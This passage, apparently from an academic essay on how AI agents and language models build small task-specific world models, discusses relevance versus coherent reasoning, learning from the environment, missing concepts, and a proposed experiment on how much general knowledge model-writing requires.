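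The knowledge needed to choose a model differs from the knowledge needed to reason with it. A system can suggest that an injury could affect a match if it loosely associates injuries with strength, even if it has no single consistent set of predictions covering injuries, kettles and traffic. Wong and colleagues suspect that language models are relatively good at suggesting what is relevant and less good at combining evidence into a coherent whole. If so, a broad store of knowledge can be fragmented, as Keil thinks people's is, and still supply the parts for a small, coherent model. This would also suit agents that are much smaller than their world, as all agents are according to the big world hypothesis.

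How much an agent has to know in advance also depends on what it can learn from the situation. Lehrach and colleagues' system gets the relevant factors from a rule book. In Chen and colleagues' account, the imagined path directs the eye to the next obstacle. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent can press a button and see what changes. A robot with a broken kettle has some of these advantages, since it can read the manual, open the case and follow the wires.

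Failure can also show that a small model is missing something without showing what to add. If a kettle still doesn't heat water after the robot replaces the heating element, the robot has to know that kettles contain thermostats, find the thermostat by looking, or ask someone. The concepts available to a system limit how good a small model it can build. Wong and colleagues' system, for example, could not represent an injury that affects only later matches until the researchers gave it functions for "before" and "after", and it generally struggled to invent concepts that its examples lacked.

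An experimenter could measure how much general knowledge is necessary by keeping the planner fixed and changing only the system that writes the models. The attempt to train small language models to write game programs is a step towards this. If a small language model trained only on games could write accurate programs for unfamiliar games, choosing what to include in a model would require much less general knowledge than the objection implies, at least for problems with written rules. Broad knowledge should matter more for most household problems, because nobody has written down their rules.
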